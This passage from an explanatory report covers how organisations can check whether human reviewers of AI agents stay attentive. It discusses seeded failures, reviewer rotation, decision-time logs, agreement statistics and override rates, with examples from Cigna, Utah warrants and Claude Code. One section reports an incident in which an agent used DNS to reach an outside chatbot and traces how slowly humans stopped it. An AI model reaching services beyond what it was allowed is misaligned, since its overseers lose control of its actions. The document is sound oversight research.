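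The planted claims are necessary because real missed errors are rare. If reviewers approve about four faulty payments in every 940, as the attentive reviewer in the earlier example did, a four-person team re-examining 48 payments a week would find about ten missed errors a year, too few for practice. With two planted claims per session, 12 reviewers would produce about 290 results every 12 weeks, roughly the number needed in each period to detect a fall in the group's unaided hit rate from 80% to 70%. Errors would be far more common in these sessions than in the live queue, so the insurer should compare the scores only with those from earlier sessions.

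### A year with 12 reviewers and three AI systems

Suppose the insurer has one agent that drafts payments, one that changes policies and one that answers complaints. A team of four reviewers checks each agent's work, and each reviewer stays on a team for 12 months. The four joined three months apart, so one member of each team moves at the start of every quarter. The table labels the 12 reviewers A to L and lists each team's longest-serving member first. Before the first move, A to D check payments, E to H check policy changes and I to L check replies to complaints.

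| Start of | Who moves | Payments | Policies | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A to policies, E to complaints, I to payments | B, C, D, I | F, G, H, A | J, K, L, E |
| April | B to complaints, F to payments, J to policies | C, D, I, F | G, H, A, J | K, L, E, B |
| July | C to policies, G to complaints, K to payments | D, I, F, K | H, A, J, C | L, E, B, G |
| October | D to complaints, H to payments, L to policies | I, F, K, H | A, J, C, L | E, B, G, D |

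Just after each change, a team's members have nine, six, three and zero months of experience with their agent, an average of four and a half months. Just before the next change, the average is seven and a half months. If everyone moved in January instead, the average over the year would still be six months, but each team would start the year with no experience with its agent.

The moves alternate direction so that the original teams don't re-form. If people always went from payments to policies, from policies to complaints and from complaints to payments, A, B, C and D would all be together again by October, checking a different agent with the same shared blind spots. In this schedule, each team ends the year with two people from each of the other two original teams. If the pattern repeats in the second year, everyone moves to the agent they haven't yet checked, so nobody returns to an old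 queue for two years.

In the last two weeks before a move, the three people about to change queues spend their mornings in their new one. They decide cases first and then compare notes with the reviewer they will replace. This takes 15 working days a quarter across the team, or about 2% of its time. The unaided half-days take another 10%. In a newcomer's first month, the colleague's payments in the unaided sessions should come mainly from the reviewer who has just left the queue, because new auditors seem best at finding old errors.

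A 12-month term is a judgement, since no study shows how long reviewers of AI can stay on one assignment before familiarity does harm. A much shorter term would interfere with testing. At 20 seeded failures a week, it takes 20 weeks to collect the 400 results that would justify a serious decision about a reviewer. If the reviewer changed queues before then, the results would come from queues of different difficulty and couldn't simply be added together.

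The schedule also lets the insurer check whether 12 months is too long. In every quarter, three reviewers are in their first three months with an agent and three are in their last three. Each group sees about 780 seeded failures a quarter, enough to detect a difference in hit rates much smaller than 80% versus 70%. Both groups work at the same time, so a new version of an agent affects both and is less likely to distort the comparison. If hit rates rise with experience and never fall, rotation is doing more harm than good, and the insurer could lengthen the term. The insurer should shorten the term if hit rates fall after nine months.

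The insurer would need a separate test to find out whether the unaided half-days preserve skill. It could assign the half-days to six of the 12 reviewers, chosen at random, for the first six months. At the beginning and end of that period, it could test all 12 without AI on 50 faulty claims mixed with sound ones. With so few people, the test would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 13 percentage points or more. If several companies ran the same test and pooled their results, they could detect a smaller effect.

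## Using decision time as a sign of attention

Seeded failures can take months to reveal a decline in one reviewer, because each person sees only a few a week. Decision time, the time a reviewer spends on an item before deciding, is available for every item, so at 1,000 payments a week the insurer could see within a week or two that a reviewer had begun to hurry. But decision time is weaker evidence than a missed test. It can show that a reviewer decided too quickly to have read the whole claim, but it can't confirm that a slower reviewer read it all.

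### Measuring the look and not the wait

Decision time is easy to confuse with response lag, which is how long an item waits for a human to review or remedy it. Suppose an agent submits a payment at 9:00, and the reviewer opens it at 11:40 and approves it two seconds later. If the log records only the submission and the approval, the two-second review appears to have taken two hours and 40 minutes.

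*Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of how judges in Utah review police requests for search warrants, avoids this problem because the state's software also records when a judge first opens each request. As far as the researchers know, no other state keeps that record.

People leave items open while they do something else, so the insurer's software should record not only when the reviewer opens an item but also when they scroll, open a document or move the mouse. Here is an invented log for one payment.

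| Time | What the reviewer does | Seconds counted |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40:00 | Opens the payment | – |
| 11:40:45 | Reaches the end of the draft | 45 |
| 11:41:10 | Opens the policy record | 25 |
| 11:41:40 | Scrolls through the policy record | 30 |
| 11:53:40 | Moves the mouse again | 60 |
| 11:54:00 | Approves | 20 |

The payment was open for 14 minutes, but the reviewer touched nothing for 12 minutes straight. The software shouldn't discard every pause, because people also read without touching anything. Here it counts at most 60 seconds of each pause, about the time it takes to read 250 words, so the decision time is three minutes.

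The insurer should report medians, because a few forgotten items can distort an average. The mean review time in Utah was 22 minutes and 45 seconds, but it falls to 9 minutes and 3 seconds without the 17 longest of the 33,465 reviews. The median is 3 minutes and 3 seconds either way.

This difference matters in a dispute over the study. The Utah judiciary says the underlying data contain inaccuracies and that its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026). The data may have faults, but an average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three minutes.

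Approvals and rejections also need separate figures. Utah judges took a median of 2 minutes and 50 seconds to approve a request and 6 minutes and 54 seconds to deny one. If the insurer combined the times for both, a reviewer who rejected fewer payments would seem to be speeding up even if each kind of decision took as long as before.

### Too fast to have read it

At 250 words a minute, a 600-word item takes 144 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves it in ten seconds would have to read 3,600 words a minute, so they can't have read it in full.

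A fair threshold should allow for fast readers. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, but lawyers and judges probably read legal texts faster, and people can scan for particular words at 600 a minute or more. The warrant researchers allowed for up to 650 words a minute, a pace at which the 600-word item takes 55 seconds. The insurer could flag only approvals made in less than 55 seconds.

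Before questioning reviewers about fast decisions, an organization should work out how long a full day's reading would take. Reading 200 items of 600 words at 250 words a minute takes eight hours, not counting breaks, attachments or time to think. If the items are that long, whoever set the workload is at fault for hasty approvals.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PXDX flagged tests and treatments that didn't match a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for them. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

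Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases each had cleared. Those counts would have exposed the problem even without timing data. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would have left less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

Appeals would have revealed much less. One patient, himself a doctor, persisted until an outside reviewer found his $350 blood test medically necessary, seven months after he had it. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so an insurer that counts only lost appeals will miss most of its errors.

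Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and that the reviews took place after patients had received care.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The patients' insurance plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors controlled the software. The judge disagreed, finding that the plan didn't let an algorithm make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025).

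The same ruling shows why an organisation should log how it handled each item. The judge found that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PXDX, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the process hadn't been used on their claims and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it had.

No court has decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a scheduling request that both sides filed in August, mentions a second class action in Connecticut over the same process. Under the proposed timetable, written arguments over whether the California case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

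### When a short time has an innocent explanation

Most cases are less clear than Cigna's. In Utah, the median request had 979 words and the median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds, which implies a reading speed of about 350 words a minute. A practised reader could manage that. The fastest tenth of approvals are more worrying. They took 57 seconds or less, and reading a request of median length in that time would require more than 1,000 words a minute.

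Judges, lawyers and academics suggested several innocent explanations, and the researchers tested them:

- **Routine cases.** Requests for blood tests in drink-driving cases are short and formulaic. Leaving them out raised the median approval time only to 3 minutes and 11 seconds.
- **Standard wording.** Judges may skip the parts that appear in every request. The researchers used a language model to isolate the facts of each case, which cut the median length to 465 words. Many approvals were still too quick for the judge to have read all the facts.
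- **Near-copies.** Officers often file almost identical requests for several suspects. Leaving out requests that closely matched another lowered the median to 2 minutes and 38 seconds, when one would expect it to rise.
- **Items seen before.** A judge who has already denied a request may need to check only the corrected part. Counting first submissions alone raised the median by three seconds.

These checks make it unlikely that familiarity explains most of the speed, but they don't show that the fast approvals were wrong. The state kept the text of approved requests only, and nobody knows how long a proper review should take. The researchers also couldn't rule out that judges sometimes saw enough to decide after reading only part of a request.

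Decision time is also harder to interpret in AI review because some of the checking may happen before the reviewer opens the approval screen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 developers, found that they also set limits on a coding agent in advance, planned the work with it and watched it run. A developer who has done all that may reasonably approve the result in seconds. The timing log would not distinguish them from someone who approves just as quickly because they treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

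### Times that fall and times that don't rise

Mitchell and colleagues propose two warning signs that don't depend on reading speed. One is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The other is that reviews take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

The insurer could detect the first sign quickly. If its decision times varied as much as those for the Utah approvals, 1,000 payments a week would usually be enough to reveal a 13% fall in a reviewer's median decision time from one week to the next. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70% would take nearly 15 weeks of seeded failures in each of the two periods being compared.

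Decision times also fall for harmless reasons. The reviewer may have learned where to look, or the agent may now write shorter drafts. The English mammogram readers, for example, sped up over a long session without finding significantly fewer cancers. A fall in decision time is therefore a reason to check the reviewer's results on seeded failures, but it doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is paying less attention.

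For the second sign, the Utah researchers measured the correlation between the length of a request and the time a judge took to approve it. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded there was no meaningful relationship, although length had a statistically significant effect once they controlled for other factors.

That conclusion is probably too strong. A standard correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and some approvals took as long as 43 hours. The study's medians for different types of crime suggest otherwise.

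| Type of crime | Median words | Median approval time | Implied words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3 min 25 s | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3 min 49 s | 371 |

Judges took nearly twice as long on the longest type as on the shortest, so as a group they responded to length. Within each type, however, the researchers' plots show that decision times varied widely at every length.

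The insurer should therefore sort payments into simple, medium and complex before the reviewer sees them, and compare each reviewer's median time across the three groups. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a duplicate invoice and the same on a disputed flood claim is probably giving the claim too little attention.

### Whether slower reviewers catch more

Colonoscopy provides some of the strongest evidence that time matters. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while they withdraw the camera. According to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, one major analysis found that each extra minute of withdrawal was associated with a 3.6% increase in the rate at which doctors found adenomas. Leading professional societies recommend that withdrawal take at least six minutes, not counting time spent removing growths.

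In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, detection rose steadily with withdrawal time in both sexes and every age group. But time was only a moderate guide to any single examination. If one examination found an adenoma and another didn't, the one that found it would be longer about 70% of the time.

These are associations, so careful doctors may both take longer and find more. Finding something can also lengthen an examination, which is why the six-minute standard excludes time spent removing what was found. The same happens in an approval queue when a reviewer notices an odd account number and stops to investigate. This may partly explain why the Utah judges' denials were slower.

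Slower decisions aren't reliably better. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help them find rare targets in Jeremy Wolfe's experiments, and time spent explained little of the variation in catch rates across the experiments on checking AI. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at the evidence that would reveal the error.

The insurer can measure the relationship between decision time and hit rate in its own queue. For each seeded failure, it can take the reviewer's median time on the ten ordinary payments just before it, which the planted error can't have affected. It should then compare each reviewer's hit rate after quick runs with the same reviewer's hit rate after slow ones, since quick reviewers may differ from slow ones in skill. Ten reviewers who each meet 20 seeded failures a week would together produce enough results in about three weeks to distinguish a hit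 rate of 80% from one of 70%.

### Why a minimum time teaches people to wait

Locking the "approve" button for, say, 55 seconds to prevent hasty approvals does not make reviewers check the payments. A reviewer can open a payment, look at a phone and approve when the button unlocks. For someone who would otherwise approve at once, the lock adds about three hours of waiting over 200 payments without adding any checking. It also ruins decision time as a sign of attention, because every review lasts at least 55 seconds and nobody can tell from the log whether the reviewer was reading or waiting.

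The six-minute standard in colonoscopy may work better than timing decisions on an approval screen because the doctor is moving the camera through the bowel during that time. The timer on an approval screen runs even when nobody is looking. Not counting idle time helps a little, but a reviewer who knows the rule can keep scrolling without reading.

It makes more sense to leave the button unlocked and send a sample of very fast approvals to a second person. The reviewer can still approve a simple payment quickly, and the insurer learns whether quick approvals contain more errors than others. If they don't, the insurer should lower the threshold or drop it. Asking reviewers to enter the policy's expiry date before approving would also slow them down, but it would make them find the evidence.

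### Timing logs as workplace surveillance

A log detailed enough to show whether a reviewer opened the policy record can also reveal when they took a toilet break. Cigna's scorecards show how easily records of review speed can be used to count output. If an insurer praises reviewers for clearing the queue quickly, it can hardly treat their short decision times as evidence of carelessness.

The law on such monitoring is unsettled even for simple measures. France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Employee monitoring*. The authority objected to several measures taken from workers' handheld scanners, including one that flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another that recorded idle periods of ten minutes or more. France's highest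 administrative court later reversed the findings against these measures and cut the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land.

In an approval queue, the first measure resembles a reading-time threshold, and the second is what the insurer's software calculates when it removes idle time. The court's decision makes such measures easier to defend in France, but it doesn't make them harmless or settle the law elsewhere.

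To store less data, the insurer can have the software delete the gaps between clicks as soon as it has worked out the decision time, keeping one number per item. Managers can see team medians, while individual times go only to the person who runs the seeded tests. Reviewers should know what the software records and what consequences the records can have. Reading speed varies with age and eyesight, so the insurer should compare reviewers with their own past times and not rank them against each other.

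### How long the agent keeps going

Even a careful review may come too late if the agent has already acted. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposes measuring response lag as the sum of three delays. It illustrates them with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot.

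| Delay | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|
| From the agent's action to an automated monitor's flag | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the flag to the start of human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review to a remedy | 2.5 hours |

A company that measured only how long it took a person to start reviewing the run would report 18 minutes. But the run lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, nearly 90% of it after the review began. At the insurer, an agent that paid a claim every two minutes without waiting for approval would pay 84 claims in that time.

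The three figures don't show why stopping the run took so long. The reviewer may have needed time to understand what was happening, or may have lacked the authority to stop it. If authority is the problem, letting reviewers pause an agent before they finish investigating would shorten the delay far more than faster flagging could. The insurer can find out where its own delays occur by planting a failure in a test account and recording when the monitor flags it, when someone opens it and when the agent stops.

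Response lag also shows when reviewers have too much to do. Apollo Research gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At their usual 50 a week, people at Anthropic would need nearly two years to clear them. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

The insurer should look at decision time and response lag together, because faster reviews can be less careful. A reviewer with seven hours for 200 payments has 126 seconds for each. If the number rises to 300, the reviewer must either cut that to 84 seconds or leave 100 payments waiting at the end of the day. If a manager sets a target only for response lag, reviewers will probably shorten their reviews.

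## Using consistency and override rates as signs of judgement

A reviewer's decisions offer some evidence of whether they reached a judgement of their own, which decision time doesn't show. An organisation can check whether a reviewer decides the same case the same way weeks later, whether two reviewers agree when neither can see the other's answer, and how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate). None of these checks requires knowing the right answers, which makes them easy to carry out but also easy to misread. For example, a reviewer who approves everything will be perfectly consistent.

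### The same case twice

Medical researchers often ask one specialist to read the same material twice. In *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*, a pathologist rescored a set of biopsy slides after eight weeks without seeing the first scores.

An eight-week gap would suit the insurer too, since a reviewer handles about 8,000 payments in that time and will probably remember only the strangest. The insurer should use prepared claims with known answers, so that each repeat also measures accuracy. It has to change the claimant's name, the claim number and the dates on the second copy. Otherwise a careful reviewer may reject that copy as a duplicate, and the insurer would record a correct decision as a change of mind.

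Specialists sometimes reach different answers when they judge the same case twice. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which pathologists scored samples for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment, then scored them again on the second day. Over 4,441 pairs of readings, they gave the same answer 95.9% of the time at one cut-off and 91.4% at another. Specialists are less consistent on ambiguous cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies months after diagnosing them and agreed with themselves on 92% of invasive cancers, but on only 53% of benign samples with abnormal-looking cells. The insurer should therefore compare a reviewer's consistency with that of colleagues on the same claims, not with 100%.

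The direction of the changes can be more informative than their number. If ten verdicts change, five in each direction, the cause is probably ordinary inconsistency. If nine of the ten change from rejection to approval, the reviewer has probably become more willing to approve, because chance produces a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

### Two reviewers and the agreement trap

To measure agreement, the insurer gives the same claim to two reviewers and hides each one's decision from the other. Both should see the proposed payment but not the agent's explanation, or they may agree only because the same text persuaded them.

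The share of matching answers is a misleading sign of judgement when reviewers approve nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of claims at random, without reading them. Both would approve 94.09% of claims (0.97 × 0.97) and both would reject 0.09% (0.03 × 0.03), so they would agree on about 94%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

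Chance agreement is how often two people with those approval rates would agree if their decisions were unrelated. Here it is 94%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement normally gives a kappa of 1, but if both people approve everything, observed and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for use during breast surgery, two pathologists agreed on whether a specimen was suitable 98.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. They agreed on tumour type less often (93.8%), but with a higher kappa (0.88). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 96% agreement on suitability and 47% on tumour type.

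Kappa can also mislead. In the signal detection example, the invented attentive reviewer rejects 80% of faulty payments and 4.9% of sound ones. Another invented reviewer has the same ability but approves more readily, rejecting 50% of faulty payments and 0.6% of sound ones. The table pairs each with a colleague who has the same rejection rates but makes unrelated mistakes. It also includes the reviewers who don't read the claims.

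| Pair | Errors each person catches | Agreement, live queue (2% faulty) | Kappa, live queue | Kappa, practice set (50% faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 90.2% | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Readier to approve | 50% | 97.8% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Approve 97% at random | 3% | 94.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Approve everything | 0% | 100% | Undefined | Undefined |

In the live queue, the pair who approve more readily have higher agreement and a higher kappa than the attentive pair, though each misses two and a half times as many errors. The attentive pair disagree mostly about sound payments that one of them finds suspicious. A manager who set a kappa target for the live queue would encourage reviewers to approve more.

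The insurer should therefore measure agreement on a prepared set in which half the claims are faulty, and always report it with the hit rate. A prepared set also takes less work, because 100 claims would give the attentive pair's kappa a margin of error of about ±0.16, while the live queue would need about 1,000 double-checked payments for similar precision.

### How much professionals disagree anyway

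*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes how a customer of a financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. Staff at both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but they returned very different quotes. A noise audit deliberately creates this situation by having several professionals judge identical cases independently.

According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein asked 828 executives how much expert judgements would vary, and the median answer was 10%. When two of the three ran a noise audit at an insurance company, underwriters' prices for the same policy differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters' payouts for the same claim differed by a median of 43%. If the difference is a share of the pair's average, 43% is the gap between payouts of £8,000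 and £12,400.

Experts who judge AI output disagree as well. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without knowing which system produced them. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.57, and they agreed least on whether an idea was sound.

Two reviewers who often disagree may both be working carefully, and very close agreement can be more worrying. If adjusters' payouts on identical claims differ by 43% when they work alone and by 3% once they see the agent's figure, that figure is probably determining the payouts. Customers may benefit from the consistency, but a second adjuster who has seen the same figure adds little as an independent check.

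### Why clinicians ignore alerts

Medicine has long experience with people overriding computers. Patient record systems warn clinicians about drug interactions and remind them about vaccinations and tests. Earlier research found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. A high override rate is a worrying sign in this setting because overriding means dismissing a warning, but in an approval queue, where it means rejecting the agent's proposal, the worrying sign is a low rate.

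Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They compared the effects of clinicians' workload, how many reminders they got per visit, and how many of those repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient that year.

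Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. But acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians showed no general sign of growing used to new reminders and ceasing to respond. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Clinicians accepted too few drug alerts (less than 1%) for the same analysis to show much about them.

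Mitchell and colleagues cite this study when they propose tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. The study supports that proposal only weakly, because it measured workload over a year, not tiredness within a day. It is better evidence that repeated prompts are a problem, though the cause is still uncertain. Repetition may lead clinicians to ignore reminders, but an ignored reminder may also come back at the next visit, so ignoring reminders could cause the repetition.

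An override doesn't show inattention either. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode it again 88% of the time, but they didn't check which overrides were correct. Many clinicians may have had the same good reason as before. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for something else.

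In other research that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial did fall over time, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. After one hospital removed irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. An insurer can similarly stop the agent from resubmitting a payment that a reviewer has already rejected, unless something has changed.

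### Tracking the override rate

To interpret a change in the override rate, it helps to know what the rate consists of:

override rate = share faulty × hit rate + share sound × false alarm rate

The next table applies this to the same two invented reviewers.

| Situation | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer, 2% of payments faulty | 6.4% |
| Attentive reviewer, agent makes half as many errors | 5.6% |
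| Attentive reviewer, agent makes no errors | 4.9% |
| Reviewer readier to approve, 2% of payments faulty | 1.6% |

Three-quarters of the attentive reviewer's rejections are false alarms, so a better agent lowers the override rate only a little. Even a perfect agent would leave the rate at 4.9%, so if it drops to 1.6%, the reviewer must be rejecting fewer sound payments. The reviewer may be checking less carefully, or the agent may now be writing clearer drafts that raise fewer needless suspicions. Planted clean items can help to distinguish the two, because their wording doesn't change when the agent does.

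The insurer should also calculate the rate separately for simple and complex claims. Suppose reviewers reject 2% of simple claims and 12% of complex ones. If complex claims shrink from half the queue to a fifth, the overall rate falls from 7% to 4% although nobody has changed how they judge either kind.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often as the work gets more complex. Agents probably make more mistakes on hard claims, so a reviewer who rejects 6% of simple claims and 2% of disputed flood claims may be deferring to the agent on the claims that are hardest to judge. But the agent may also be unusually good at flood claims, and the only way to find out is to check the ones the reviewer approved.

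### Why Claude Code users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users are telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Suppose 1% of prompts are for dangerous commands. Users who approve 97% of all prompts could be rejecting every dangerous command and about 2% of the safe ones, or rejecting 3% of each at random.

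The higher rejection rate for plans also doesn't show that users catch more errors in them. A plan may be easier to judge because it explains several steps at once and comes at a natural pause. But people can also reject a safe, competent plan because they wanted something else.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Most commands are safe | Experts check a random sample of approved commands and find almost none that users should have rejected |
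| Users approve out of habit | Users approve planted dangerous commands, and do so more often after many prompts |
| Plans are easier to judge | Users who see a flawed step in a plan reject it more often than users randomly assigned to see it in a prompt |
| Plans are a matter of preference | Users who reject a plan mostly ask for a different approach and seldom point out an error |

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers supports the habit explanation, but other explanations could also be true. Users may approve without reading and still be right nearly every time.

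Changes in settings also make the trend hard to interpret. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A user who gets 100 prompts and rejects three has an override rate of 3%. If a new rule lets 50 of the safe commands run automatically, the user rejects three of 50, and the rate doubles to 6% even though the user's judgement hasn't changed.

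### When there is no right answer

Some decisions, such as whether to repair or replace a damaged kitchen, have two defensible answers. A reviewer who accepts the agent's choice on one of these hasn't missed an error, so seeded failures can't show whether the reviewer made a judgement.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, measured this kind of deference. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farms. They made four choices about the analysis, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

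For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue honestly for its side, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, when chance would give 50%. The effect of the agent's preference on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

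KIberblick also reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions. When they had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. This switching is another reason to be cautious about relying on reviewers to decide first.

The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture.

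The result also shows why agreement between reviewers can be a poor sign of judgement. If two analysts each follow their agent 86% of the time, they will agree on about 76% of choices when their agents favour the same option and 24% when their agents favour opposite options. In practice, colleagues who use the same model will usually get the same advice. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

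Following the agent may have been reasonable. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The analysts were new to farming, and the agent had instructions to take a side, so people who know the subject or use an agent that presents both options may defer less.

An insurer could copy the design with closed claims, so that the experiment affects no customer's payment. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would see a draft that recommends repair, and the other half would see one that recommends replacement. The difference between the two groups in the share choosing repair measures deference. For the analysts, it was 72 percentage points. About 26 decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference half that size.

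### Which patterns should trigger a seeded test

Each warning sign has at least one harmless explanation.

| Pattern in one reviewer's work | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Override rate falls sharply at the same level of difficulty | The agent has improved or writes clearer drafts |
| Override rate is no higher for complex claims than for simple ones | The agent handles both equally well |
| Verdicts on repeated cases move towards approval | The reviewer has learned that some odd-looking claims are sound |
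| Reviewer opens no more documents when more money is at stake | The main screen already shows the evidence |
| Decision times fall while approvals hold steady | The reviewer has learned where to look |

Acting on every sign would waste a lot of time. Suppose each of the five signs gives a false warning about a given reviewer in 5% of months. A team of 12 would then get three false warnings a month. If the insurer acted only when a reviewer showed two signs in the same month, it would get about three false warnings a year. That calculation assumes the signs are independent, but a new version of the agent could set off several at once for the whole team, so the insurer should first check whether colleagues on the same queue show the same change.

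A reviewer who shows two signs that colleagues don't share should take a seeded test, such as a practice session with 50 faulty and 50 sound claims. Meanwhile, the insurer should keep planting errors in the live queue at the usual rate and have a colleague re-check some of the reviewer's recent approvals blind. It should not take action against the reviewer based on the signs alone.

Routine seeded tests should continue even when nothing looks wrong. A reviewer who rejects every claim above £5,000 and approves the rest would be perfectly consistent, keep a steady override rate and probably reject complex claims more often than simple ones. They could still approve every small payment to the wrong account.

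## Costing a programme and auditing someone else's

Seeded failures, repeat cases and rotation all take time that reviewers could spend on real work. A manager needs to know how much time before starting a programme. An outside assessor needs to know how much a serious programme would take, because one that takes very little may be documented but mostly not carried out.

### A yearly budget for 20 reviewers

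Suppose a larger insurer has 20 reviewers who each check 200 payments a day, spend two minutes on each payment, work 220 days a year and cost £30 an hour. Every figure in this budget is illustrative.

Seeding at 2% adds four items to each reviewer's day, and repeat cases at 1% add two. Reviewers change tasks 12 times a day and lose two minutes each time. The insurer also writes a library of 500 seeded failures. Each failure takes an hour to write, including the checks on the answer key.

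| Item | Minutes per reviewer per day | Hours per year, whole team | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded failures | 8 | 587 | £17,600 |
| Repeat cases | 4 | 293 | £8,800 |
| Changeovers | 24 | 1,760 | £52,800 |
| Library | – | 500 | £15,000 |
| Total | 36 | 3,140 | £94,200 |

The programme takes 3,140 hours a year, which adds 11% to the about 29,300 hours spent reviewing real payments. Changeovers take up more than half of the programme's hours. The next table shows how the programme's total changes if one assumption is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

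| Assumption | Total hours if halved | Total hours if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes of changeovers a day | 2,260 | 4,900 |
| Seeding rate of 2% | 2,847 | 3,727 |
| One hour to write each seeded failure | 2,890 | 3,640 |
| Repeat rate of 1% | 2,993 | 3,433 |

Two minutes per changeover may be optimistic. If each wasted five minutes, as in the earlier rotation example, the total would rise to 5,780 hours. However, the airport studies give little reason to have 12 changeovers a day, or about one every half-hour. Changing roughly every hour would save 880 hours, as much as the seeded failures and repeat cases take together. A manager who needs to cut the budget should therefore reduce changeovers first and keep the tests.

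The budgeted library of 500 seeded failures is also too small for the seeding rate. At four a day, each reviewer meets 880 a year, so they would see most of the library twice. The insurer could write 380 more, which would take another 380 hours. Or it could halve the seeding rate, but then it would need 200 working days instead of 100 to collect the 400 results needed to justify a serious decision about a reviewer.

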